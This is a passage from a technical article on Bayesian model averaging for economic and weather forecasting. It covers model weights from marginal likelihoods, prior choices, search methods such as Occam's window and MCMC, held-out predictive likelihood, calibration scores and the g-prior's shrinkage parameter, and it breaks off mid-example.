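# Bayesian Model Averaging for Forecasting: Model Weights, Shrinkage and Calibration

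## What Bayesian model averaging is and how probability forecasts are judged

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) is a statistical method for combining the forecasts of several models. It weights each model's forecast by the probability that the model is the true one among the candidates, given the data so far. Economists use it to forecast growth and inflation, and meteorologists use a variant for temperature, wind and rain.

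Bayesian model averaging addresses the common problem of not knowing which model is right. An economist who wants to forecast inflation can build one model on unemployment, another on money growth and a third on past inflation alone. All three may fit past data fairly well and still disagree about next year. The usual practice is to run a test, keep the model that does best and report its forecast with a margin of error. That margin assumes the chosen model is true, so it leaves out any doubt about the choice. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) warned in *Bayesian model averaging*, a tutorial for statisticians, that this practice leads to "over-confident inferences".

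Choosing a single model can hide a lot of uncertainty. Steel's (2018) survey, *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, describes a study by Durlauf and colleagues that applied 20 models to the question of whether capital punishment deters murder. The estimates of net lives saved per execution ranged from minus 63.6 to plus 20.9. The survey also describes an example closer to forecasting, in which David Hendry had selected a single model of UK inflation from annual data for 1865 to 1991. Later researchers compared it with the roughly one million models that can be built from 20 candidate variables. Hendry's model ranked second, with a probability below 10%. The top model had a probability of 20%, so a forecaster who used only that model would have ignored alternatives with a combined probability of 80%.

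### The forecast as a weighted average

Bayesian statistics expresses every uncertainty as a probability. It starts with a *prior*, the probability of each possibility before seeing the data. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data under each possibility. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two and rescales the products to add up to one. The result is the *posterior*, the probability of each possibility after seeing the data.

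Suppose two models of inflation, A and B, each have a prior probability of 0.5, and the observed data have probability 0.03 under A and 0.01 under B. Multiplying each prior by the corresponding probability of the data gives 0.015 and 0.005. Dividing these by their sum, 0.02, gives posterior probabilities of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.

BMA uses the theorem at two levels, once for the unknown numbers inside each model (its parameters, such as regression coefficients) and once for the models themselves. Write y for the data in hand, z for the future value, Mᵢ for the i-th candidate model and θᵢ for its parameters. The vertical bar means "given". The BMA forecast is then

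p(z | y) = Σ P(Mᵢ | y) × p(z | y, Mᵢ),

where Σ adds up the terms for all the candidates. On the left stands the combined *predictive density*, a forecast in the form of a full probability distribution over the future value. The last factor, p(z | y, Mᵢ), is the predictive density of model i alone. It is itself an average, because nobody knows the model's parameters exactly:

p(z | y, Mᵢ) = ∫ p(z | y, θᵢ, Mᵢ) p(θᵢ | y, Mᵢ) dθᵢ.

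Here p(θᵢ | y, Mᵢ) is the posterior of the parameters, so parameter values that suit the data count for more. The weight P(Mᵢ | y) is the *posterior model probability*, and Bayes' theorem gives it as

P(Mᵢ | y) = p(y | Mᵢ) P(Mᵢ) / p(y),

with P(Mᵢ) for the prior probability of the model and p(y) for the sum of the numerators over all candidates. The remaining piece, p(y | Mᵢ), is the *marginal likelihood*: the probability the model gave to the observed data before seeing them, averaged over its prior on its parameters. Most of the labour in BMA goes into calculating it.

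If model A forecasts inflation of 2% and model B 3%, each as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, then weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give a combined forecast with a mean of 2.25%. The Stata manual's *Introduction to Bayesian model averaging* splits the variance of such a forecast into two parts. The first is the average of the models' own variances, here 0.25, and the second is the spread of the models' means around the combined mean, here 0.1875. They add up to 0.4375, which is a standard deviation of 0.66 points. Using model A alone would give a standard deviation of 0.5 points, because it leaves out the uncertainty about which model to use.

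A *linear pool* is any weighted average of predictive densities. BMA is the linear pool whose weights are posterior model probabilities.

### How the method developed

The idea predates practical methods for using it. Fragoso and Louzada (2015) trace combined predictions of this kind to a 1965 paper by H. V. Roberts, and Edward Leamer described the full procedure in his 1978 book *Specification Searches*. Min and Zellner applied it in 1993, in work that also gives one of the standard results on its accuracy.

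The number of possible models held Bayesian model averaging back. If a regression may include or leave out each of k variables, there are 2 to the power k models. Steel notes in *Bayesian Model Averaging and Forecasting* that one well-known dataset on economic growth has 67 candidate variables, which gives about 1.5 × 10²⁰ models, too many for any computer to go through one by one. In *Bayesian Model Averaging for Linear Regression Models*, Raftery, Madigan and Hoeting (1997) acknowledged that averaging over every combination of predictors is often impractical and offered two alternatives. The first, Occam's window, discards models far less probable than the best one, along with models that contain a simpler and more probable model. The second, Markov chain Monte Carlo, takes a random walk through the set of models and spends more time on the probable ones.

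Two years later, Hoeting and colleagues published a tutorial with worked examples in which BMA improved predictions on data held back from the fitting. In a comment printed with it, the statistician David Draper was less impressed by one example, which sorted patients with liver cirrhosis into risk groups. Of the patients BMA put in the high-risk group, 81% died, compared with 75% and 72% for two methods that select a single model. These differences are small, given that each figure has a standard error of 5 or 6 percentage points and comes from one random split of the data. Draper suspected that the gain from averaging depends mostly on the ratio of observations to predictors, and shrinks as data become plentiful.

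The literature nevertheless grew quickly. In November 2018, Steel found over 39,000 Google Scholar results for "Bayesian" and "model averaging", more than half from the preceding decade. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, lists BMA as an ensemble method, alongside collections of independently trained neural networks, and cites a 2025 application to climate projections.

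### Judging a forecast that is a distribution

A *point forecast* is a single number, such as "inflation will be 2.25%". Forecasters can judge it by its error, which is 0.75 percentage points if inflation turns out to be 3%. A density forecast is harder to judge because almost any outcome is possible under it. Forecasters judge it by two criteria.

The first is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of a hundred 90% intervals, about ninety should contain the outcome. Draper's comment gives the example of a regression that predicts body fat from 13 predictors with 251 observations. The model's 90% intervals contained 95.0% of the outcomes in the data used for fitting, but only 86.4% (±3.3) in fresh data. That shortfall is only about one standard error, so it is weak evidence on its own. Draper also simulated a dataset ten times as large with the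 same structure, and coverage on fresh data was 89.2% (±0.9). Draper interpreted these results to mean that a model fitted to few observations has intervals that cover too much of its own data and too little of fresh data, and that both errors shrink as the number of observations grows.

*Sharpness* is how narrow the predictive densities are. Model A's 90% interval runs from about 1.2% to 2.8%, which is sharper than one from 0% to 4%. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the outcomes. Good forecasts need both. A forecaster who issues the long-run historical distribution of inflation every year may be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are too wide to be useful.

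Forecasters check calibration across a whole distribution with the *probability integral transform* (PIT), the probability a forecast gave to values at or below the one that occurred. If inflation comes in at 3%, the PIT is 0.98 under model A alone and 0.86 under the BMA combination. A single PIT value is weak evidence about calibration. If the forecasts are calibrated, PIT values from many of them should spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth below 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on.

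Scores combine calibration and sharpness in one number. The *log score* is the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the value that occurred, so higher is better. (Many papers flip the sign, so lower is better.) At an outcome of 2%, where the favoured model A is exactly right, A scores −0.23 and the combination −0.47. At an outcome of 3%, where the other model does well, A scores −2.23 and the combination −1.27. Compared with using A alone, averaging therefore lowers the score by 0.24 in the first case and raises it by 0.96 in the second.

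The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) measures the distance between the forecast distribution and the outcome, in the outcome's own units, so lower is better. If Q(x) is the probability that the forecast gives to values up to x, and z is the outcome, then

CRPS = ∫ [Q(x) − 1(x ≥ z)]² dx,

where 1(x ≥ z) equals one from the outcome upwards and zero below it. For a point forecast it reduces to the absolute error. At an outcome of 3%, model A has a CRPS of 0.73 percentage points and the combination 0.48.

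Both scores are *proper*, which means that forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting a distribution other than the one they believe in. The log score penalizes surprises more heavily. Had inflation reached 5%, model A's log score would have fallen to −18.2, while its CRPS would have risen only to 2.7. One such year can decide a comparison by log score, and the ranking of methods can change with the choice of score.

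### When BMA gives the best forecast, and what that assumes

The classical result is that no forecast has a better expected log score than BMA when the true model is among the candidates and the priors are right. Steel credits Madigan and Raftery (1994) with the comparison against single models. The proof takes a line. Suppose the future value really does follow the BMA density p, and let q be any rival density. The expected log score of p minus that of q is

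∫ p(z) log [p(z) / q(z)] dz,

a quantity that is never negative and is zero only if q and p are the same. Everything therefore hangs on the supposition.

In this setup, a model is drawn at random from the list according to the prior model probabilities, and its parameter values are drawn from their prior. The model then generates both the past data and the future value. BMA is best on average over repetitions of this process, but not necessarily in any particular repetition.

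Suppose model A gives rain a probability of 0.8 and model B gives it 0.4, with posterior weights of 0.75 and 0.25 as before, so that BMA gives 0.7. If A is true, forecasting 0.8 beats BMA by 0.03 in expected log score. If B is true, BMA beats the 0.8 forecast by 0.19. Weighting these differences by 0.75 and 0.25 gives BMA an average advantage of 0.03. The example supports critics who have objected that BMA does no better than a correctly specified single model. Steel quotes Edward George's reply that the comparison is irrelevant, since a forecaster who is unsure of the model cannot specify the correct one with certainty.

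Similar results hold for other yardsticks. Min and Zellner showed that the mean of the BMA forecast minimises expected squared error, provided the set of models is exhaustive, though Francis Diebold warned in 1991 that point forecasts from BMA could suffer in large samples if it is not. Raftery and Zheng (2003) reported that BMA intervals are calibrated, in that an interval with a stated probability of 90% covers the truth at least 90% of the time on average. Besher and colleagues, on the other hand, mark BMA as having no coverage guarantee. The two statements are compatible. The Raftery and Zheng result again assumes that the data come from the BMA distribution itself, whereas Besher and colleagues are asking for a guarantee that does not depend on the model. (The BMA they describe is also mainly the weather forecasters' variant, which fits its weights to past forecasts.)

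Statisticians call a problem *M-closed* if the true process is among the candidate models and *M-open* if it is not. Forecasting a die with three candidate sets of odds, one of which the manufacturer actually used, is M-closed. Forecasting an economy with three regressions is M-open, since hardly any economist would claim that one of them is the true process. Most of the theory covers the M-closed case. In the M-open case even the meaning of the weights is disputed, because it seems odd to assign a probability of being true to a model known to be false. Steel prefers to read the prior as a belief about which models are "useful proxies for" the true process. That is a reasonable basis for still using the formula, but the optimality result doesn't carry over, because its proof assumes the lottery.

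The requirement that the priors be right is demanding even in the M-closed case. Posterior model probabilities are usually much more sensitive to the priors than estimates within a single model are, and Steel notes that this sensitivity does not fade as the sample grows.

### Two meanings of shrinkage

Several of those settings control *shrinkage*, a word that the forecasting literature uses for two different operations.

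Coefficient shrinkage pulls the estimated effect of each variable within a model towards zero, on the view that estimates from limited data tend to be too large in magnitude. In the regression models most common in BMA, the amount of shrinkage depends on the *prior-variance parameter* φ (called g in many papers), which sets how far from zero the coefficients are expected to be. The model's estimate is the ordinary least-squares estimate multiplied by φ/(1 + φ). With φ = 4, the multiplier is 0.8, so a coefficient of 2.0 becomes 1.6. With φ = 99, the multiplier is 0.99, so the coefficient barely changes.

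Shrinkage of weights works across models. It pulls the weights of a combination towards equality, on the view that past performance is a noisy guide to which model to trust. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1, pulled halfway, become 0.7 and 0.3, while the coefficients inside each model stay the same. Diebold and Pauly did this in 1990 for combinations of forecasts, using a prior from the same family that BMA applies to regression coefficients, which has made the two kinds of shrinkage easier to confuse. They are also linked in practice, because φ enters the marginal likelihood, so changing it to control the shrinkage of the coefficients also changes the model weights.

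## Computing the posterior probability of each model

To compute each candidate model's posterior probability, a forecaster multiplies its prior probability by its marginal likelihood, then divides by the sum of these products over all the candidates. This takes a line of code once the forecaster has these inputs. The harder parts are calculating the marginal likelihoods, choosing the prior probabilities and coping with a list of models too long to go through.

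### An example with three models

Suppose three models forecast next year's inflation at 2%, 3% and 5%, each with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The forecaster gives them equal prior probabilities, and the natural logarithms of their marginal likelihoods on past data are −140, −142 and −145. The largest marginal likelihood is only about 10⁻⁶¹, and a longer record would give numbers too small for a computer to store. Programs therefore subtract the largest logarithm from all three before exponentiating. This multiplies every product of prior probability and marginal likelihood by the same constant, which cancels when each product is divided by their sum.

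| Model's forecast | Log marginal likelihood | After subtracting the largest | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −140 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.876 |
| 3% | −142 | −2 | 0.135 | 0.118 |
| 5% | −145 | −5 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

The exponentials add up to 1.142, and dividing each by that sum gives the weights. The combined forecast has a mean of 0.876 × 2 + 0.118 × 3 + 0.006 × 5, or about 2.14%.

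The variance splits into the same two parts as in the earlier two-model example, and the split takes only a few lines to derive. Write wᵢ for the weight of model i, μᵢ and σᵢ for the mean and standard deviation of its forecast, and μ for the combined mean. The variance of any uncertain quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Under model i the average of z² is σᵢ² + μᵢ², so under the combination

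Var(z | y) = Σ wᵢ(σᵢ² + μᵢ²) − μ² = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)².

The second equality holds because Σ wᵢμᵢ = μ, which makes Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)² equal to Σ wᵢμᵢ² − μ². The within-model variance, Σ wᵢσᵢ², is 1 here, and the between-model variance, Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)², is 0.153. The total variance is therefore 1.153, and the standard deviation is about 1.07 points.

The standard deviation of the combined forecast is barely more than the 1 point of each model alone, because one model has 88% of the weight. The model that forecasts 5% inflation has a weight of only 0.006, but it still accounts for almost a third of the between-model variance because its forecast is so far from the others. The unlikely models also raise the chance of inflation above 5%, from 0.13% under the 2% model alone to about 0.7% under the combination.

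### The marginal likelihood as a forecasting record

The probability of two observations is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Carrying this on through all n observations and taking logarithms gives

log p(y | M) = Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, M), summed over t = 1, …, n.

Each term is the log score of a one-step-ahead forecast that uses only the earlier data. If the record in the example is 100 quarters long, the 2% model had an average log score of −1.40 per quarter. *Models and Selection Criteria for Regression and Classification* (2013) points out that, with equal priors, the model with the most weight is the one whose one-step-ahead forecasts would have had the highest total log score. When the order of the observations carries no information, as in a survey of households, any order gives the same total. *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*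 (2019) proves that the log score is the only sequential score that evaluates models coherently in this way.

The sum explains why BMA so often ends with nearly all the weight on one model. Over 100 quarters the 2% model beat the 3% model by 2 in total, or 0.02 per quarter, which means it typically gave the outcome a density about 2% higher. This advantage is too small to notice in any one quarter, but it compounds. If it continues, the odds in favor of the 2% model are 7.4 to 1 after 100 quarters, about 400 to 1 after 300 and 22,000 to 1 after 500. Chance can hide the advantage at first. If the quarterly differences are independent with a standard deviation of 0.3, the random part of the gap is typically about 3 after 100 quarters, more than the true advantage of 2. But the random part grows only with the square root of the number of quarters, so after 2,500 quarters it is about 15, while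 the advantage is 50.

Nothing in this argument requires the winning model to be true. Eklund (2006), in *Essays on Forecasting and Bayesian Model Averaging*, a doctoral thesis, cites a proof by Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez that when every candidate is wrong, the marginal likelihood eventually selects the one closest to the true process, measured by expected log score. Two wrong models of almost equal quality therefore end up with weights near 1 and 0, even if a mixture of them would forecast better. (Tempering the marginal likelihood slows this down, and a forgetting factor limits how much of the record counts.)

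The early terms of the sum are the weak point because, before any data arrive, a model's forecast depends entirely on the prior for its parameters. Suppose a series varies around an unknown level with a standard deviation of 1, and two versions of a model differ only in the prior for that level. Both priors are normal distributions centred on zero, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 100. If the first observation is 1, the narrow version gets a log score of −1.52 and the wide version −5.52, because the wide version's forecast is spread over hundreds of units. If the observations go on averaging 1, the second adds 0.06 to the gap, and the next 48 together add less than 0.04.

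By then the two versions estimate the level at 0.98 and 1.00, each with a standard deviation of 0.14, so their forecasts are practically the same. Yet the odds between them are 60 to 1, almost entirely because of a single observation. *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (2017) points out that this sensitivity is hard to spot because the features of the prior that cause it may not visibly affect the estimates. A completely flat prior doesn't solve the problem. Over an infinite range it has no definite height, so the marginal likelihood contains an arbitrary constant. Steel notes that this constant cancels for parameters that all the models share, such as the intercept of a regression, but not for parameters that appear in only some of them.

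### Calculating the marginal likelihood

Linear regressions with the usual prior have an exact formula. For a model with kᵢ predictors that explains a share Rᵢ² of the variance in the data, Steel gives it as

p(y | Mᵢ) ∝ (1 + φ)^((n − 1 − kᵢ)/2) × [1 + φ(1 − Rᵢ²)]^(−(n − 1)/2).

Suppose there are 100 observations, φ is 100, and adding a fourth predictor raises R² from 0.50 to 0.51. The better fit multiplies the marginal likelihood by 2.7, but the additional coefficient divides it by 10, so the smaller model's marginal likelihood is 3.8 times as large. This penalty for size depends on φ and arises for the same reason as the gap between the narrow and wide priors, which is that every unknown coefficient makes the early forecasts more diffuse.

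Most other models need simulation. One widely used method, from Siddhartha Chib, rearranges Bayes' theorem to read

p(y | M) = p(y | θ, M) p(θ | M) / p(θ | y, M),

which is true at every value of θ. The forecaster picks one value where the posterior is high, computes the numerator directly and estimates the denominator from simulated draws. Bridge sampling, an alternative, works for any model whose posterior the forecaster can simulate. There are also simulators that take in the observations one at a time. These produce the terms of the sum as they go, so the marginal likelihood comes with "almost no additional computation", according to *Adaptive Sequential Posterior Simulators for Massively Parallel Computing Environments* (2013).

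A cruder shortcut avoids the prior altogether. The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) of a model with d estimated parameters is −2 log L + d log n, where L is the highest likelihood that any parameter values achieve. Its users approximate the marginal likelihood by exp(−BIC/2) and proceed as before. To see what this leaves out, write θ* for the best-fitting parameter values and J for the information about them in an average observation. For large n, a standard expansion gives

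log p(y | M) ≈ log L − (d/2) log n + [log p(θ* | M) + (d/2) log 2π − ½ log |J|].

BIC drops the bracketed term, which contains the prior. This term stays about the same size as n grows, so it becomes negligible relative to a log marginal likelihood in the hundreds. But the weights depend on differences in log marginal likelihood between models, so dropping the term multiplies the odds by a roughly constant factor, however long the record is.

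In the example of the unknown level, BIC overstates the log marginal likelihood by 0.5 under the narrow prior and by 4.6 under the wide one, whether there are 50 observations or 5,000. The error is smaller under the narrow prior because that prior holds as much information as one observation, which makes it a unit information prior. In regressions, this corresponds to setting φ equal to n, and Steel notes that the log odds between models then behave like BIC in large samples. Using BIC is therefore much like adopting a unit information prior, even when that prior doesn't suit the problem.

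### Prior probabilities for the models

Giving every model the same prior probability, 2⁻ᵏ with k candidate predictors, puts most of the probability on models of middling size, because there are far more of them than small or large ones. In the growth dataset with 67 candidate variables, Steel counts 8.7 × 10⁸ models with seven predictors and 1.4 × 10¹⁹ with 33. Equal probabilities therefore imply an expected size of 33.5 predictors and a 95% probability that the number lies between 26 and 41, which few economists believe about growth.

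The *binomial* prior lets the forecaster choose the expected size. It includes each predictor independently with probability w, so that

P(Mᵢ) = w^kᵢ (1 − w)^(k − kᵢ),

and the expected size is wk. Setting w to 0.5 brings back equal probabilities. For an expected size of 7 out of 67, w is 7/67, and each additional predictor then divides the prior probability of a model by 60/7, or about 8.6. In the regression example, where the marginal likelihood favoured the smaller model by 3.8 to 1, this prior would raise the odds to about 32 to 1. The prior is also confident about the total, with a standard deviation of only 2.5 predictors around the expected 7.

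A forecaster who is unsure of w can give it a prior of its own. If that is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the result is the *beta-binomial* prior,

P(Mᵢ) = B(a + kᵢ, b + k − kᵢ) / B(a, b),

where B is the beta function. Ley and Steel (2008), in *On the Effect of Prior Assumptions in Bayesian Model Averaging*, studied how such choices affect the results. As Steel's survey reports, they proposed fixing a at 1 and b at (k − m)/m, so that the forecaster only has to name an expected size m. With m at 7, the standard deviation of the size is 6.7 predictors instead of 2.5, which leaves the data much more say. The survey shows that the choice of m is critical under the binomial prior and matters much less under the beta-binomial.

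Unlike a binomial prior with a fixed w, the beta-binomial prior also corrects for the number of candidate predictors. With a and b both equal to 1, every model size from 0 to k has the same probability, and models of the same size share it equally. The model without predictors is then 10 times as probable as any one-predictor model if there are 10 candidates, and 67 times as probable if there are 67. This correction is sensible because having more candidates makes it more likely that one will fit well by chance.

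Simulations support this choice. Porwal and Raftery (2022), in *Effect of Model Space Priors on Statistical Inference with Model Uncertainty*, compared eight priors over models in simulations based on 14 real datasets. Beta-binomial priors did best on average across estimation and prediction, ahead of equal probabilities. Recent "complexity priors", which penalise large models heavily, did relatively poorly. Steel reports that Giannone and colleagues similarly found, using economic data, that very tight priors favouring small models made predictions worse.

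None of these priors corrects for near-duplicate models. If the forecaster in the three-model example adds a near-copy of the 3% model, the two versions together get a weight of 0.21, up from 0.118 for the original alone, though the evidence hasn't changed. Edward George called this problem dilution and proposed lowering the prior probability of models that resemble each other. The correction may not matter much for forecasting. Steel describes a comparison by Moser and Hofmarcher in which an equal prior and a dilution prior predicted about equally well but led to very different conclusions about which variables belonged in the model.

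### Searching a large set of models

With 100 candidate predictors, there are about 10³⁰ models. Eklund calculates that a computer evaluating 10¹² models per second would need roughly 32 billion years to evaluate them all.

Occam's window, the pruning method of Raftery and colleagues, changes the weights only slightly in a small example from *The Gaussian linear model*, a chapter of an online textbook on Bayesian econometrics. The simulated data contain 1,000 observations and 10 candidate predictors, three of which affect the outcome. The exact calculation over all 1,024 models gives the true model a probability of 0.771. A program that combines BIC with Occam's window, and drops any model less than a fiftieth as probable as the best, keeps eight models and gives the true one 0.791. The other seven each have one superfluous predictor. The best of them has a BIC about 6 points higher than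 the true model's, which means odds of about e³, or 20 to 1, in favour of the true model. Most of the difference between the two probabilities seems to come from the pruning, because the discarded models held roughly 2.5% of the probability and the program redistributes it among the models it keeps. An error of this size is harmless, but it would be larger with hundreds of weak predictors, where thousands of discarded models can together hold most of the probability.

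Markov chain Monte Carlo takes a random walk (the chain) through the models. At each step, the program picks a predictor at random and proposes to add it if it is absent or remove it if it is present. If the proposed model has a higher product of prior probability and marginal likelihood, the chain moves there. If not, it moves with a probability equal to the proposed model's product divided by the current model's. If the 2% and 3% models were neighbours in this walk, the chain would always accept a proposed move from the 3% model to the 2% model and would accept the reverse with probability 0.135. In the long run, it would spend 7.4 times as long at the 2% model as at the 3% model, which matches the ratio of their weights.

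A forecaster can weight each model by its share of the chain's visits, or compute exact weights among the visited models. Eklund computed exact weights, and estimated in simulations with 15 predictors that the visited models held 95% to 98% of the total probability. Steel reports a warning from García-Donato and Martínez-Beneito that exact weights can be biased, even though they look more accurate, because the search determines which models enter the sum. If the two kinds of weight disagree, the chain has not run long enough.

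The simple walk is inefficient when there are many candidate predictors and good models contain few of them. With 1,000 candidates and five in the current model, 99.5% of proposals add a predictor, and the chain rejects nearly all of these. Lamnisos and colleagues proposed additions, removals and swaps with equal probability and automatically tuned how many predictors to change at once. Steel reports that this was almost 30 times as efficient as the simple walk on a problem with 1,224 genes and 62 observations. Later samplers have been used with over 22,000 candidates.

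### Scoring models only on held-out data

Forecasters can't work out a separate prior for each of a million regressions, so they use a vague default for all of them. In a joint chapter, Eklund and Sune Karlsson argue that with such a prior the marginal likelihood is no longer a real test of forecasting. Once the settings are fixed, the data enter the regression formula above only through R², which measures how well the model fits the observations used to estimate it. A model that overfits the sample can therefore get a high weight.

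The remedy in that chapter is the *predictive likelihood*, which leaves out the early terms of the sum. The forecaster uses the first n₀ observations to turn the prior into a posterior and scores the model only on the rest:

log p(yₙ₀₊₁, …, yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₀, M) = log p(y₁, …, yₙ | M) − log p(y₁, …, yₙ₀ | M).

The predictive likelihood then replaces the marginal likelihood in the formula for the weights, so the weights are no longer, strictly speaking, posterior model probabilities. The split affects only the weights, and each model's forecast still uses all the data. In the example of the unknown level, setting aside the first observation cuts the gap between the narrow and the wide prior from 4.1 to 0.1.

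For regressions, Eklund and Karlsson split the predictive likelihood into the fit to the training data, a penalty for model size and forecast accuracy on the held-out data. The accuracy part compares each model's forecast errors with the uncertainty the model implied, so a model with narrow forecast distributions and large errors does badly. The penalty divides the predictive likelihood by about √(n/n₀) for each additional predictor. With 70% of the data held out, this factor is 1.8, compared with 10 in the earlier regression example, so the weight spreads over more models.

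If one of the candidate models is true, the predictive likelihood has the drawback of giving it less weight than the marginal likelihood does. Eklund and Karlsson simulated 100 datasets of 380 observations, with five relevant predictors among 15 candidates. The marginal likelihood gave the true model an average weight of 79%, while the predictive likelihood gave it 50%, even with nearly all the data held out to score the models. The forecasts were about equally good, because parameters are easy to estimate from so much data. When Eklund and Karlsson withheld two of the relevant predictors, so that no candidate model was true, the predictive likelihood forecast better, and holding out about 70% of the data worked well. The predictive likelihood also forecast better when a coefficient changed sign late in the sample, at observation 190 of 230. Its root mean squared error (the square root of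 the average squared forecast error) was 3.17, against 3.65 with the marginal likelihood. In the simulations with such breaks, the largest gains came from holding out about 40% of the data, so the best share to hold out depends on the series.

Their application to Swedish inflation gave a larger difference. With 77 candidate predictors and quarterly data from 1983, they forecast inflation four quarters ahead for 1999 to 2003. The root mean squared error was 0.94 percentage points with the predictive likelihood and 1.52 with the marginal likelihood, which standard BMA uses. A forecast that inflation would not change had an error of 1.03, slightly worse than the predictive likelihood but much better than standard BMA. Twenty overlapping forecasts from one country are limited evidence, though they agree with the simulations.

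When models forecast several variables at once, the predictive likelihood has the further advantage that it can be computed for only the variable of interest. Central banks often use *vector autoregressions*, in which each series depends on past values of all the series in the model. Suppose one such model contains GDP and an interest rate, another contains GDP and stock prices, and only GDP matters to the forecaster. The marginal likelihood scores each model on all its variables, so the comparison also depends on how well the first model predicts the interest rate and the second predicts stock prices. It even depends on units, since measuring the interest rate in basis points instead of percentage points lowers the log marginal likelihood by 4.6 per quarter without changing the GDP forecasts. In *Bayesian Forecast Combination for VAR Models*, Andersson and Karlsson (2007) solved this by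 scoring each model only on its predictive density for the variable of interest, averaged over the possible values of the others.

The log marginal likelihood is a sum of one-step scores, and a model that forecasts next quarter's GDP well may forecast next year's poorly. Andersson and Karlsson also scored models at longer horizons, where the predictive likelihood adds up the log densities that each model gave to outcomes, for example, four or eight quarters ahead. These scores turned out to be noisy. In their simulations, one variable helped to forecast the target and five others were mostly irrelevant. With one-step scores and 70 observations held out, models containing the useful variable had a combined weight of 0.92, while those containing the most favoured irrelevant variable had 0.15. With eight-step scores, the weights were 0.28 and 0.20, because forecasts that far ahead are so wide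 under every model that the outcomes hardly discriminate between them. Andersson and Karlsson found that scoring at a single short horizon generally worked best, though using several horizons may be more robust.

For US GDP growth, Andersson and Karlsson used one-step scores to combine 988 models, each with up to four of 19 series. They compared the combination with a simple autoregression, which forecasts GDP from its own last two values. The autoregression's error was 23% larger than the combination's one quarter ahead and 4% larger four quarters ahead, but from five quarters on the autoregression was slightly better. Each horizon had at most 30 forecasts, so Andersson and Karlsson did no formal tests.

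Estimates of the predictive likelihood can also be inaccurate. The usual method draws many parameter values from the posterior, computes the density of the next observation under each, and averages these densities. *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers* (Gustafsson and Villani, 2026) shows that this method is unreliable when the observation is an outlier. A few draws then dominate the average, so the result varies widely between runs. The estimated log predictive likelihood also tends to be too low, because the logarithm of a noisy average is on average below the logarithm of the true value.

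They demonstrated the problem with a three-variable model of the US economy, scored on 200 quarters from 1970 to 2019. When they used this method to choose how strongly to shrink the coefficients, five runs on identical data gave settings of 0.40, 0.80, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.45. Much of the instability came from the third quarter of 1980, when interest rates fell unexpectedly. Even with 20,000 draws, that quarter alone could move the total log predictive likelihood by 4 or 5, enough to change the odds between two models by a factor of 50 to 150. When they instead used Chib's method to compute the log predictive likelihood as the difference between two log marginal likelihoods, they got a setting of 0.50 in one run and 0.55 in the other four.

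The difference method was still more precise when the model had heavier-tailed errors, which make outliers less extreme. Across 50 runs, its total had a standard deviation of 0.14 and took 2.5 seconds to compute, compared with 0.54 and 27 seconds for the averaging method. But it directly gives only a one-step score for all the variables together, and the predictive likelihood is most useful for scoring forecasts of GDP alone or at a horizon of a year. Forecasters who need those scores still have to average over draws, and should repeat the simulation with different random seeds to see whether the weights change.

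## Setting the prior-variance parameter in regression models

Forecasters can cope with a vague prior by scoring models on held-out data or by choosing the prior more carefully. In a regression, choosing the prior mostly means setting the prior-variance parameter φ. A very large φ can badly distort the model weights, even though it barely changes the coefficients.

### The g-prior

Arnold Zellner proposed the usual prior for regression coefficients, the *g-prior*, in 1986. Wright (2003), in *Bayesian Model Averaging and Exchange Rate Forecasts*, writes it as follows. Let Y be the T observations of the variable to forecast, X the table of values of the model's p predictors, β the coefficients and σ² the variance of the errors. The prior for β is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance

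φσ²(X'X)⁻¹,

where X' is X with its rows and columns swapped. With a single predictor x, X'X is the sum of its squared values, so the prior variance is φσ²/Σx². Without the φ, this is the squared standard error of the least-squares estimate. The prior standard deviation is therefore √φ standard errors. A φ of 1 gives the prior as much information as the whole sample, and a φ of T gives it as much as one observation.

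The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean of zero and the least-squares estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. These weights are in the ratio 1/φ to 1, so the estimate's share is 1/(1 + 1/φ) = φ/(1 + φ), the multiplier given earlier.

Tying the prior to X'X leaves the forecaster only one number to choose, φ, and ensures that changing a predictor's units does not change the marginal likelihood. The drawback is that a fixed φ makes the prior tighter as the sample grows. With φ = 1, the multiplier is 0.5 whether there are 100 observations or 100,000.

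The marginal likelihood takes a few lines to derive. Given σ, the model implies that Y has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²(I + φH), where I is the identity matrix and H = X(X'X)⁻¹X' turns Y into its least-squares fitted values. H leaves p directions unchanged and sends the other T − p to zero. The determinant of I + φH is therefore (1 + φ)^p, and its inverse is I − [φ/(1 + φ)]H. Putting these into the normal density and averaging over σ², with the standard vague prior proportional to 1/σ², gives

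p(Y | M) ∝ (1 + φ)^(−p/2) S^(−T), where

S² = Y'Y − [φ/(1 + φ)] Y'X(X'X)⁻¹X'Y.

This is nearly Steel's formula, except that Wright, unlike Steel, applies the g-prior to the intercept as well.

For forecasts h periods ahead, Wright changes the exponent of S from −T to −T/h. Twelve-month changes measured every month overlap, so 100 of them contain much less information than 100 non-overlapping observations. The adjustment makes the weights much less sensitive to differences in fit. With h at 12, it reduces odds of 13 to 1 between two models of the same size to 1.2 to 1.

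Some papers, including Fernández, Ley and Steel's *Benchmark Priors for Bayesian Model Averaging*, define g as the inverse of φ, so a g of 1/n in that paper corresponds to a φ of n. Entering the paper's g of 0.01 into a program that expects φ will shrink every coefficient almost to zero, whereas the equivalent φ of 100 causes almost no shrinkage.

### How φ changes the weights

Suppose there are 100 observations and two models with one predictor each and no intercept. The stronger predictor explains 10% of Y'Y, the sum of squared observations, and the weaker one explains 5%. (This share is the *uncentred* R², because it measures variation around zero instead of around the mean.) Then S² is Y'Y × [1 − φR²/(1 + φ)], and the odds in favour of the stronger model are

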